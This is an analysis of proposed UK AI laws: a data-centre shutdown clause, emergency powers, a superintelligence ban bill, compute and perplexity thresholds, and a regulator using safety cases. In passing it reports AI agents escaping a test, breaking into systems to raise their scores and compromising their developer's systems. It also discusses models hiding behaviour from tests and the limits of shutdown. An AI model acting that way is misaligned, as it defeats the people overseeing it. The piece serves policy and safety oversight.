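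Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, said the power would also help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil. The proposed text does not support this, because it requires a compromise to have already happened and counts an AI system only if a substantial number of people in Britain, or an essential service, can use it. An unreleased model that broke out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July, would not count.

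The clause is stronger on preparation. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown order, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could not reopen until they had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Breaking these rules would be a crime, and officials who reasonably suspected a breach could close the premises or turn systems off themselves. The minister would have to explain any order to Parliament within seven days.

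The legislation's text requires notice to operators only after officials have stepped in. Its special right of challenge in the High Court covers that intervention but not the minister's original order, though an operator could still ask for an ordinary judicial review of the order. Computer Weekly reported broader protections, saying that operators would get as much notice as possible and could challenge a decision in the High Court.

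### The Lords version and the government's refusal

The bill went to the Lords without the clause. In August Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding tabled a revised version, which appears in UK Parliament's running list of amendments. This version requires only that the AI system behind the emergency be operating from a data centre, so a minister could respond to an unreleased model by closing the data centre. The duties to prepare also apply to "AI providers", meaning anyone who deploys AI on a substantial scale, and the maximum sentence for ignoring those duties is two years in prison. After the redrafting, the safeguards on notice and court relief refer to the wrong subsections, though this would be easy to correct.

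Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

The Cabinet Office rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI in September. It said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026, quoting the BBC). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also thought switching off access would do little to protect people in Britain from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

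Both are right that a British switch could not prevent a foreign company from building a dangerous system, which is a reason not to rely on one to control AI development. But that limit does not justify denying ministers the power to stop an attack running on machines in Slough. The government evidently sees some value in such powers, because it was asking Parliament for one in another part of the same bill.

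### Powers that ministers have or will soon have

Part 4 of the bill would let ministers give national security directions to the organisations it regulates. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs in February that the government lacked powers to make these organisations act against a serious cyber-attack, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026). A minister could give a direction if someone had compromised an organisation's systems, or threatened to, in a way that endangered national security. The direction would have to be necessary and proportionate, and could require the organisation to disable goods or facilities or to take other steps that the clause doesn't list.

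Since the bill also brings data centres under regulation, a minister could probably use Part 4 to order one to shut down. That would be legally harder if the data centre was working properly while a customer's AI agent attacked somebody else. The government's proposed definition of a compromise includes unauthorised use of a system, but a customer who rents the machines is authorised to use them. The minister might have to direct the victim to disconnect instead.

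Part 4 gives ministers less power over a model, because most AI developers are not regulated organisations. Government amendments published in September would let ministers extend these directions to other companies whose goods or services are essential. Both Houses would normally have to approve the extension first. In an urgent case, it could take effect immediately but would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved it. Ministers could then issue a direction within hours, because they may skip consultation where it is impracticable or would harm national security.

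The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is already law and is broader. It lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to energy, money, health services or communications. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including requisitioning property and prohibiting specified activities. They could therefore close a British data centre or forbid anyone in Britain to run a particular model.

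The King normally makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone, which could take a few hours, if waiting would cause serious delay. The emergency must have started or be about to start, and existing laws must be inadequate or too slow. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Ministers have never used these powers, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so officials would be using them for the first time, possibly in a fast-moving crisis.

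The National Security and Investment Act 2021 would be little help in shutting down an AI system. It lets ministers examine and block deals that give somebody control of a company or asset, and assets include software and technical knowledge. Ministers could stop a hostile buyer from acquiring a data centre or a licence to a model's parameters. They can use an interim order to freeze a deal while officials examine it, and the first stage of the examination can last 30 working days. But the Act gives them no power to stop a company from running its own model in its own building, because that involves no acquisition.

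Ministers could therefore lawfully close a British data centre in a grave enough emergency without new clause 12, but they have no assurance that the order would work. Neither the 2004 Act nor Part 4 requires data centres to install a means of isolating AI systems or to practise using it. Sobel's proposal would require both, and these duties are its most useful part.

### Following an order through

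If an AI agent on rented machines near London started breaking into water companies' systems, someone would have to notice before it could be shut down. The water companies would see strange activity but might not know that an AI agent was behind it. The data centre's operator may see only electricity use and encrypted traffic. The developer of the underlying model would have the best records, but might not be checking them.

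Reports would reach the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which could ask AISI for advice. In June, MPs considered an amendment that would have required technical details of incidents involving machine learning to go to AISI within 72 hours. That might be quick enough for an investigation but is far too slow for an emergency. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people may not notice how powerful a system has become until it is too late. Or they may know how powerful it is but leave it running because they don't realise it is doing harm.

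A minister then has to decide, and it should be clear in advance which one. The culture department has taken over the bill, according to Mondaq, while the Cabinet Office is responsible for AISI. One of the September amendments would let the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a Cabinet Office minister, use the Part 4 powers too. That would put the decision closer to AISI's experts, but the two ministers would need to agree on who acts in an emergency.

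The bill would at least help officials find the right data centre, because operators would have to give their regulator details such as names and addresses, as Narayan explained in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026). But the data centre's operator may not be the company that officials need to contact.

| Who receives the order | What they can stop | What may stop with it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | One job, one customer's access or the whole model | The work of other customers who use the model |
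| The cloud company | A customer's account or rented machines | Everything else that the customer runs there |
| The building's operator | Power or network connections for a room or a whole site | The services of every organisation with machines there |

Shutting down a data centre to stop an AI agent could cause a hospital to lose its patient records if the hospital's cloud company has machines in the same building. According to UK Parliament, Chi Onwurah told the Commons in June that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft together have 70 to 80 per cent of the public cloud market, and that the NHS and the tax authority have multi-year agreements with major providers. She said the government does not track how much it depends on the two companies. A minister deciding whether to close a large site therefore could not be sure which public services would fail.

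A-Team Insight, a trade publication, warns that without a map of these connections, officials may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling unrelated services. Part 4's proportionality test requires the minister to weigh the harm from disabling those services, but new clause 12 does not expressly require this.

### What a developer can do in 35 seconds

OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI can do this because it runs the model, knows which machines each job is using and does not have to meet a legal test first. It can also stop one job without cutting off other users, such as a hospital. A British minister has none of these advantages, and would probably need more than 35 seconds just to reach the right person.

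The 35-second halt time starts only when somebody gives the order. In AISI's July incident, agents acted on the live internet for up to three days before anyone noticed, so cutting the halt time to one second would have made almost no difference. Stopping the output also does not undo what an agent has already done, such as stealing passwords or leaving malicious code on another company's server. OpenAI's agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after the Hugging Face attack, so the halt system needs protection from the agents it is supposed to stop.

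Parliament could require every leading developer to have a shutdown system, let outsiders test it, and keep someone on duty to take calls from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The developer would then stop the model itself, and the minister would issue an order if it refused or failed. An order might also help a company that was willing to shut down its model, because customers who lost service would find it harder to sue.

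### Systems beyond the order's reach

The most capable models mostly run on computers abroad. If an agent's software runs in a data centre near London but calls a model in Virginia, closing the data centre stops the software that carries out the agent's actions. The model keeps running, and someone can connect new software to it. Ministers could order British networks to block the connection, though a determined user could disguise it.

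The United States has more of the relevant companies and machines in its jurisdiction than the UK does. Its June order to Anthropic cut British users off from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without warning, according to a law firm's article published by NEPIC, *kill switches in artificial intelligence how businesses can manage a growing risk*. A government can therefore have a commercial model withdrawn very quickly if the developer is in its jurisdiction and obeys. American legislators are also considering an AI Kill Switch Act, which was at an early stage in September, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

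No government could shut down an open-weight model, or one whose parameters had been stolen, once copies were on thousands of private computers. An order could remove the copies from large British data centres, which would slow down anyone who needed a great deal of computing power, but it would not stop people from running a model small enough for a single office computer.

An agent that had spread across several providers would be harder still to shut down. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that companies can turn off individual servers but that very strong systems run across many. If ten providers each had an independent 95 per cent chance of stopping their copy in time, the chance of all ten succeeding would be 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. One surviving copy might be enough for the agent to spread again. Current models are poor at installing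 themselves on new machines and staying there, so this is mainly a future risk to prepare for.

### Whether the power is worth having

A shutdown order would be most useful against an attack that ran mainly on British machines whose operator would not or could not stop it. Such attacks may be rare, but governments keep many powers for rare emergencies. The cost of this one depends mostly on how much equipment and rehearsal it requires.

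A successful exercise at one cooperative data centre could falsely reassure ministers that Britain can stop a dangerous AI system, and make checking models before anyone uses them seem less urgent. Exercises would teach ministers more about the limits of shutdown powers if they included a foreign model, a provider that did not answer, and a hospital that relied on the same data centre.

The switch could also become a target. In the June debate, the MP who chairs Parliament's national security strategy committee said Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of their imported Chinese buses. New clause 12 would require data centres to install equipment for obeying a shutdown order, but leaves the design to regulations. If that equipment could be operated remotely, a hostile state that hacked it could cause the disruption the clause is meant to prevent. Telephoning staff and having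 them cut the power themselves would be slower but much harder to hack.

Ministers could also misuse the power. The definition of an AI system covers ordinary machine-learning software, and the AI need only have "contributed to" the compromise. The main protections are the requirement of a catastrophic risk and the report to Parliament. Part 4 is less transparent. In February the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament would always be able to examine secret directions, and Narayan said yes. A letter nine days later said only that the government would lay copies before Parliament by default, with an exception for national security, according to UK Parliament.

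The duties to prepare in new clause 12 would be better attached to Part 4, which has a test of proportionality. Developers and cloud companies should be the first to receive an order, because they can stop one system without closing a building. A judge should be able to review an order within days, and a committee of MPs and peers with security clearance should see every secret order.

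## Banning superintelligence: Alex Sobel's bill and the problem of definition

Alex Sobel's private member's bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, would make it a crime to build the most dangerous AI systems, whereas the kill switch he proposed in June would be used only after an AI system had helped to cause an emergency. ControlAI wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

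### The campaign and the missing debate

By December 2025 more than 100 British legislators had backed ControlAI's campaign, California Insider reported. They included Viscount Camrose, the former AI minister, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. In July 2026 Sobel put the number at over 125. The supporters had called for binding rules on the most powerful AI, a weaker demand than a ban, so the total overstates support for the bill.

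Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. He told the Commons that superintelligent AI would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government replied that day that a ban was not the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). The clause on AI incidents that ministers added to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October may be one of these measures.

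On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham in support of the bill. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) lists 15 former ministers among them, along with a former head of the civil service and politicians as far apart as Labour's John McDonnell and the Conservative Zac Goldsmith. The signatories also asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing" for an international agreement.

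The Commons was due to debate the bill at second reading on 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 private members' bills for that day, but not Sobel's. His bill was also missing from the list for 4 December. Neither list gives a reason. Being listed near the bottom would have made little difference anyway, because MPs have about five hours for these bills on a Friday and seldom get past the first few. If MPs have not reached a bill, one objection is enough to block it.

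### What the draft would prohibit

The fullest text of the bill is ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft that predates the bill's introduction. A definition that lawyers quoted in September differs from the draft's by one word, so other details may also have changed.

The draft defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) by the threat a system poses, not by its intelligence. An AI system counts if it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities (the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police) and could do serious harm to national security as a result.

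Deliberately or recklessly developing such a system would be a crime, and so would deploying or operating one. A person could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the same maximum as under the Online Safety Act. The court would normally have to order the destruction of the model and the code behind it.

Since nobody is known to have built an ASI, the bill's immediate effect would come from its rules on "precursors", the things a developer would need or achieve on the way to one:

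- **Computing power.** Large suppliers would have to record who uses their AI chips, how much and for what. Any supplier that suspected a crime under the Act would have to report it.
- **Dangerous skills.** The draft names hacking, manipulating people into causing serious harm, obtaining money, and developing weapons or similar technology. It covers systems that can do these things without meaningful human direction. The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions, such as filtering training data, to stop models from getting materially better at them.
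- **Automated AI research.** Working towards AI systems that do a substantial part of AI research by themselves would be a crime, with the same maximum penalties as building an ASI.

The rules on skills would affect today's developers. A better general model is usually also better at hacking, as the rise in AISI's test scores suggests. The draft presumes a substantial risk of ASI whenever someone's work leads to a material improvement in a listed skill. It would also require the Home Secretary to restrict abilities that are likely to carry over into a listed skill, and writing software is an obvious example.

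Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would find it hard to train a better version of Gemini there under these rules. A prosecutor would still have to prove intent or recklessness, and the precautions would have to be proportionate to the risk. But judging by its title, the bill appears to ban a machine that does not exist yet, while its text could stop most frontier development in Britain at roughly the present level. Supporters may want that outcome, and if they do, they should say so openly.

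The draft has no exemption for people who defend against AI. When AISI improves the software around a model to find out how well the model can hack, it deliberately makes an AI system better at a listed skill. The draft applies to the Crown, and therefore to government bodies, and good intentions are no defence under it. Parliament could fix this by adding one clause on authorised testing.

The draft tries to define when automated research has too little human supervision. Developers would break the law if they set out to let AI systems shape the aims, designs or methods of research without a person specifying or approving them before each important stage. A researcher could therefore approve a plan and let a model carry it out. But an employee who approved 50 plans an hour without reading them would also satisfy this requirement. The draft's definition of dangerous skills disregards human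 involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", and adding the same words here would close the gap.

The inspection powers are stronger. An inspector could enter a developer's premises and test its model there without letting the developer watch or keep the results. This would make it harder for the developer to train a model to pass the next inspection.

The Home Secretary would also have to seek a worldwide ban on ASI and hold a ministerial meeting about it every six months. Even if that failed, ministers would have to tell Parliament each year what they had tried. Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact, by contrast, would presumably let a company build ASI if it could prove it had control, since the compact's core principle, according to 10 Downing Street, is that people always keep control of AI. Donald Trump may reject even this. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is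 a strong and smart president, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

### A line drawn in advance

British law has previously set a limit on research that scientists were not yet able to reach. In 1984 a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that researchers should not keep human embryos alive for more than 14 days, when no laboratory could keep them alive for nearly that long. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and other countries adopted it. Baroness Harding used the example in the Lords in January 2026, and a colleague repeated it three days later, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026).

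The precedent shows that Parliament can act early. It is less useful as a guide to measurement, because any laboratory can check a 14-day limit, while AI has no comparable measure.

Sobel's definition is based on the outcome people fear, so it won't go out of date as chips and training methods change. But it would be hard to prove that a system meets the definition. To show that a system can override the police and the army, a tester would need to see it do something very similar, and if it succeeded, the police might no longer be able to enforce the law.

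The definition is also broad enough to cover less capable systems, because a system doesn't have to act by itself to meet it. Suppose a hostile state used a hacking model to shut down power stations while evading the intelligence services. The model would have helped to "circumvent" a human authority and damage national security. A prosecutor could argue that Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack in April, already meets the definition. The defence would answer that nobody was guarding the simulated network. A jury would have to decide who was right, and a conviction could lead to a life sentence.

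In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently ban ASI, which it defines by ability, and pause work on "advanced" AI, which it defines by computing power.

Sanders and Casar changed their description of the banned systems before introducing their bill. Their earlier summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. Their later announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" people across most domains. Under the earlier wording, someone could plausibly argue that models already on sale were illegal. Neither version specifies whether the comparison is with an average adult or the best specialist in each field. Both also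 cover any system able to disempower humanity, which is close to Sobel's test.

### Working out 10^25 operations

The pause would apply to any system trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, The Standard reported. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system.

An inspector can estimate the number of operations, C, from two quantities:

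C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens that the model reads in training. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 300 billion parameters that reads 5.5 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (5.5 × 10^12) operations, or 9.9 × 10^24, which is almost exactly the limit.

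The developers of the models below published the figures needed for the calculation.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens read | Operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10^23 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

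Most leading companies no longer publish such numbers. The research group Epoch AI estimated that more than 30 models had passed 10^25 by June 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. The threshold therefore covers models that have been on sale for years and are now far from the best. Under the American pause, a start-up could not adapt its own copy of Llama 3.1 405B to answer customers' questions.

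The threshold also misses capable models. DeepSeek-V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of the tests that DeepSeek published, with less than a tenth of the computing. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, though the true figure could be anywhere from five to 14 months. If it keeps halving every eight months, performance that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 1.25 × 10^24 in two years, well under the threshold.

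In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training rewards the successful ones. The formula 6 × N × D also leaves out the computing power used to generate those attempts, so the law would have to specify whether it counts towards the limit.

The American bill would let the head of the new department adjust the threshold every year. To know whether to raise or lower it, a government first has to decide whether it is regulating a level of danger or a group of companies. To keep covering models of the same ability, the threshold would have to fall by about 65 per cent a year. After three years it would be about 4.4 × 10^23, not far above the computation used to train GPT-3, and would begin to cover universities and small firms. The threshold would have to rise if it were to cover only the few leading developers.

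### Measuring ability by predicting text

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity as the measure.

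Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester shows the model a passage it has not seen and records the probability, p, that it gave to each token that actually came next. For n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pn) / n)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. This test is more appealing than counting operations because it measures the result, so a developer who finds a way to train an equally good predictor with fewer operations gets no advantage.

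Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He was well placed to criticise the measure because he co-wrote the 2020 paper that showed how steadily text prediction improves with more computing power. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

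All three objections look sound. Two models can predict text equally well even if only one can run a long hacking operation because only that one was trained to act as an agent. A company could stay within a limit just by making its model worse at predicting text, and the ordinary training that turns a raw model into a chatbot tends to do that without making it less useful. Reinforcement learning would let the company keep adding abilities that the limit did not measure. It also rewards agents for reaching a goal, so it could produce more of the behaviour seen at Hugging Face, where agents broke in to try to improve their scores.

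Perplexity alone also cannot show how far a model exceeds human ability, because models became better than people at predicting text years ago, when they were still worse at most jobs.

A British law could use training compute as a simple way to find the companies that should come forward, especially if ministers can also name a company that falls below the threshold. It could then base a company's duties on tests of hacking, self-copying and automated research, with rules on who runs them. The outcome that Sobel's bill describes would work better as the Act's stated purpose, which ministers would have to follow when updating the tests, than as something for a jury to judge.

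### Whether to ban it

Supporters' central argument is that losing control of a superintelligence might be permanent. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* records a peer reminding ministers of AISI's warning that the worst case could be a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". David Collingridge advised preferring mistakes that can be undone, and by that standard a ban is the safer error because Parliament can repeal it. Opponents can answer that this reasoning would justify banning almost anything that could conceivably end in catastrophe. The supporters' argument has more force here because the companies building the technology accept much of it. OpenAI has written that "no one should deploy superintelligent systems" without being able to control them, as LabourList noted. Some staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly support the proposed American ban, according to Los Angeles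 Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Supporters also point out that nobody has a proven method of controlling such a system, and AISI's directors told Burnham much the same in November. But that is an argument for a ban that ends once a method is proven, and the draft has no provision for this. Under the draft, courts must even give no credit for extra precautions meant to manage an ASI's risks if they don't help to prevent its development. A developer that had solved the control problem would have to ask Parliament to change the law. Supporters could reasonably reply that a decision this large belongs to Parliament, and that ministers would face constant lobbying if they could lift the ban themselves.

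The most common objection is that a ban would give up great benefits. Sobel replies that AI promises a great deal for science and medicine, and that only superintelligence is different. The draft weakens this reply because its rules on skills would also hold back ordinary general models. Hospitals would lose less than developers, because the draft restricts how people in Britain train models but lets them use any foreign model that is not an ASI. A hospital could therefore buy a better model trained in California.

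That gap is also why critics call a British ban futile. If the dangerous work moves to California, people in Britain face nearly the same risk and have less influence over it. ControlAI presents the bill as a first step towards an international ban, and a country asking others to stop is more convincing if it has stopped itself. Britain also has something to give up, because Google DeepMind, one of the few leading developers, is based there, but a British ban would give it up before Britain got anything in return.

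The American bill may not give Britain the partner it needs. The Los Angeles Times said in September, when Republicans controlled Congress, that the bill was unlikely to pass. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, but the bill was still in committee. It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless members pass it first, and Trump could veto a later version.

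Lawyers are likely to object most that the crime is vague. People should be able to tell in advance whether their actions are illegal, particularly when the penalty is life imprisonment, but an engineer can't look up whether a model is close to being able to subvert the government. The draft gives individuals a defence if they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known and took every reasonable step. It also lets ministers set thresholds for improvements in dangerous skills, though meeting them would not guarantee a developer protection from prosecution.

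Chemical weapons law could be a model for making the offence clearer, and ControlAI's terms "precursors" and "challenge inspections" echo the international treaty on those weapons. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 also carries a life sentence and defines the weapons broadly, partly by what somebody intends to do with a chemical. But it lists the chemicals that nobody may make or keep without a licence, so a laboratory can check whether it needs one. It also allows work on protection against chemical weapons. Sobel's bill would need a similar list of tests and thresholds, and a similar permission for AISI, before a court could fairly send anyone to prison under it.

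## A regulator with power to demand evidence and refuse release

Under Alex Sobel's bill, a jury would decide whether a developer had come too close to superintelligence. On 18 November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a regulator that could intervene much earlier, while a model was still in training, and require the developer to provide evidence for its safety claims.

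The inquiry began on 13 October. In the first session, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). MPs immediately put that evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned AISI and senior officials.

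The committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards. It wants a new regulator and an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament, according to the Society for Computers and Law. The regulator could require an independent check of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control.

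### Setting the limit

The government has not defined which harms are unacceptable, or how much risk of them is too much. Each developer applies its own limits. The committee wants ministers to set the limits because ministers answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits.

Britain has done this for other industries. In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, published *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It treats the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if one is expected more often than once in 5,000 years.

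A minister could copy that figure into an AI law, but developers could not show from experience that they had met it. By the rule of three, that would take a clean record of about 15,000 years. Chemical engineers avoid this problem by measuring how often valves and pumps fail and combining the results. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of an AI model, and one fault can affect every copy at once. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), says that experts also disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are.

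Ministers would probably have to set limits on things testers can measure. For example, they could ban the release of any model able to carry out an expert-level network attack unless its safeguards withstand a skilled attacker for a set number of hours. The number would be partly arbitrary, but Parliament could debate it in public.

### Access, independent checks and evidence before release

Developers of systems designated as high-risk would have to provide evidence for their safety claims before release and give independent evaluators meaningful access. The regulator could refuse release if they did not. This would close three of the gaps the committee identified: no legal right to see models, no outside verification, and no requirement for safety evidence before release.

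Who chooses the evaluator matters a great deal. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies would keep working with them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). METR is among the most independent of these groups, so a commercial auditor would probably feel more pressure.

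California has started to build a system for this. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two new state laws, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a register of AI auditors. In November the governor's advisers recommended that the state license the verifiers and consider assigning them to developers itself. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reported that the verifiers would have to give regulators their unredacted findings.

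The British regulator should also assign the evaluators. The committee hopes that AI assurance will become an export industry, and a firm trying to win developers' business around the world has a reason not to upset them at home.

### Training, internal use and open weights

*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models inside companies as well as public releases. The committee agrees. Developers would have to meet enforceable standards for containing a model during training, testing and internal use, and the regulator could order a pause.

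In July 2026 such a regulator could have asked OpenAI how it kept its ExploitGym agents apart. A competent inspector might have spotted the shared software store through which the agents communicated, but OpenAI's own engineers missed its importance, and an inspector working from a checklist might have done the same. The duty would do more good if it also required live monitoring, which can catch mistakes nobody anticipated.

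Since nobody can recall an open-weight model, the committee wants stronger safeguards for open-weight releases. The developer would have to provide evidence before release, including an evaluator's tests of the model with its safeguards stripped out and after retraining, on the assumption that users will do both. The regulator could also require the developer to offer the model through its own servers for some months before publishing the parameters, so that people have time to find problems while a recall is still possible.

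### One model, from notice to release

Suppose a London developer plans a model larger than any it has built. A law based on the committee's recommendations might work roughly as follows. The figures are invented, and Parliament would have to settle the details.

In January the developer tells the regulator how much computing power it will use, what it expects the model to do and how it will protect the parameters from theft. The regulator designates the model as high-risk, using criteria that ministers have set on AISI's advice. It inspects the security arrangements and does not object to training.

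In April a checkpoint does far better at hacking than the developer predicted. The committee's scheme requires a reassessment when a system's capabilities change materially, so the developer has to report the result. An independent evaluator finds that the test environment has an unnecessary internet connection. The regulator pauses the hacking tests until the developer removes the connection, and training continues.

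Training ends in June, and the developer wants its agents to use the model for research on the model's successor. At present, the developer would decide this alone. Under the new law, the regulator lets engineers use the model if full records are kept, but refuses to let agents run experiments overnight with nobody watching.

In August the developer applies to release the model. Ministers have said that safeguards against biological misuse must hold for 20 hours, but the evaluator breaks them in nine. AISI confirms that the method is general, so the regulator delays the release. In October the improved safeguards last 20 hours, and the regulator allows the developer to sell access through its own servers but not to publish the parameters.

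Ministers make no decisions about this model, which protects them from lobbying by the developer and also protects the developer from a minister who wants to look tough. The developer could challenge the regulator's decision in a court or tribunal, since the committee says firms are entitled to know what right of challenge they have.

The law would also have to specify what happens if the regulator misses a deadline. If the developer could then go ahead, an understaffed regulator would let dangerous models through just by being slow. If the developer had to wait, the same regulator could halt development. A sensible compromise would be to let the developer offer the model to a limited number of customers while the review continued.

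Updates are also difficult to regulate because, as Ludlam and colleagues point out, AI is never released in a final version. A full review of every weekly update would be absurd, but a model's performance can change within weeks. Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview a few weeks apart performed differently on AISI's harder cyber range. The regulator could require a short set of automatic tests for every update, and a full reassessment only when the results changed by more than a set amount.

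### Safety cases and their weakness

The document the developer submits in August would probably be a safety case, which is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim, such as "this model will not help a novice make a biological weapon", divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each.

Britain has long experience of safety cases. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 men in 1988, the government required offshore operators to submit them to the Health and Safety Executive. The operator knows its own platform best, so it has to find the hazards and explain how it controls them. The same approach suits frontier AI, because a rulebook would go out of date before the next model was released.

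The weakness of a safety case is that its author wants a particular answer. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, a year after BAE Systems had completed its safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, missed the errors.

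The structure of the argument can also mislead. A developer might rely on four safeguards, each with a 90 per cent chance of working. If any one of them is enough to prevent harm, and they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 0.1^4, or one in 10,000. But a model that can recognise a test and hide its behaviour might defeat the tests, the monitor and the human reviewer together. If all four safeguards are needed, the chance that they all work is 0.9^4, or about 66 per cent, again assuming independence.

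METR tested an argument of this kind in October 2026, in its *Review of the ‘Misalignment in high-stakes settings’ section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

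METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator that relied on the published document would have been too optimistic about the monitoring, which is a strong argument for giving evaluators the unredacted version.

The review also suggests that if a regulator approves a model because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, the approval should be written to lapse when the developer builds a stronger one. METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A regulator can demand better evidence, but it cannot make researchers discover a reliable test by a deadline. For some models, it may have to either refuse permission or accept evidence it knows to be poor.

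### Two bodies or one

The committee wants the regulator to be separate from AISI. Developers can now tell AISI about a weakness at little risk. If AISI could block a launch, their lawyers would want to review every message before it was sent.

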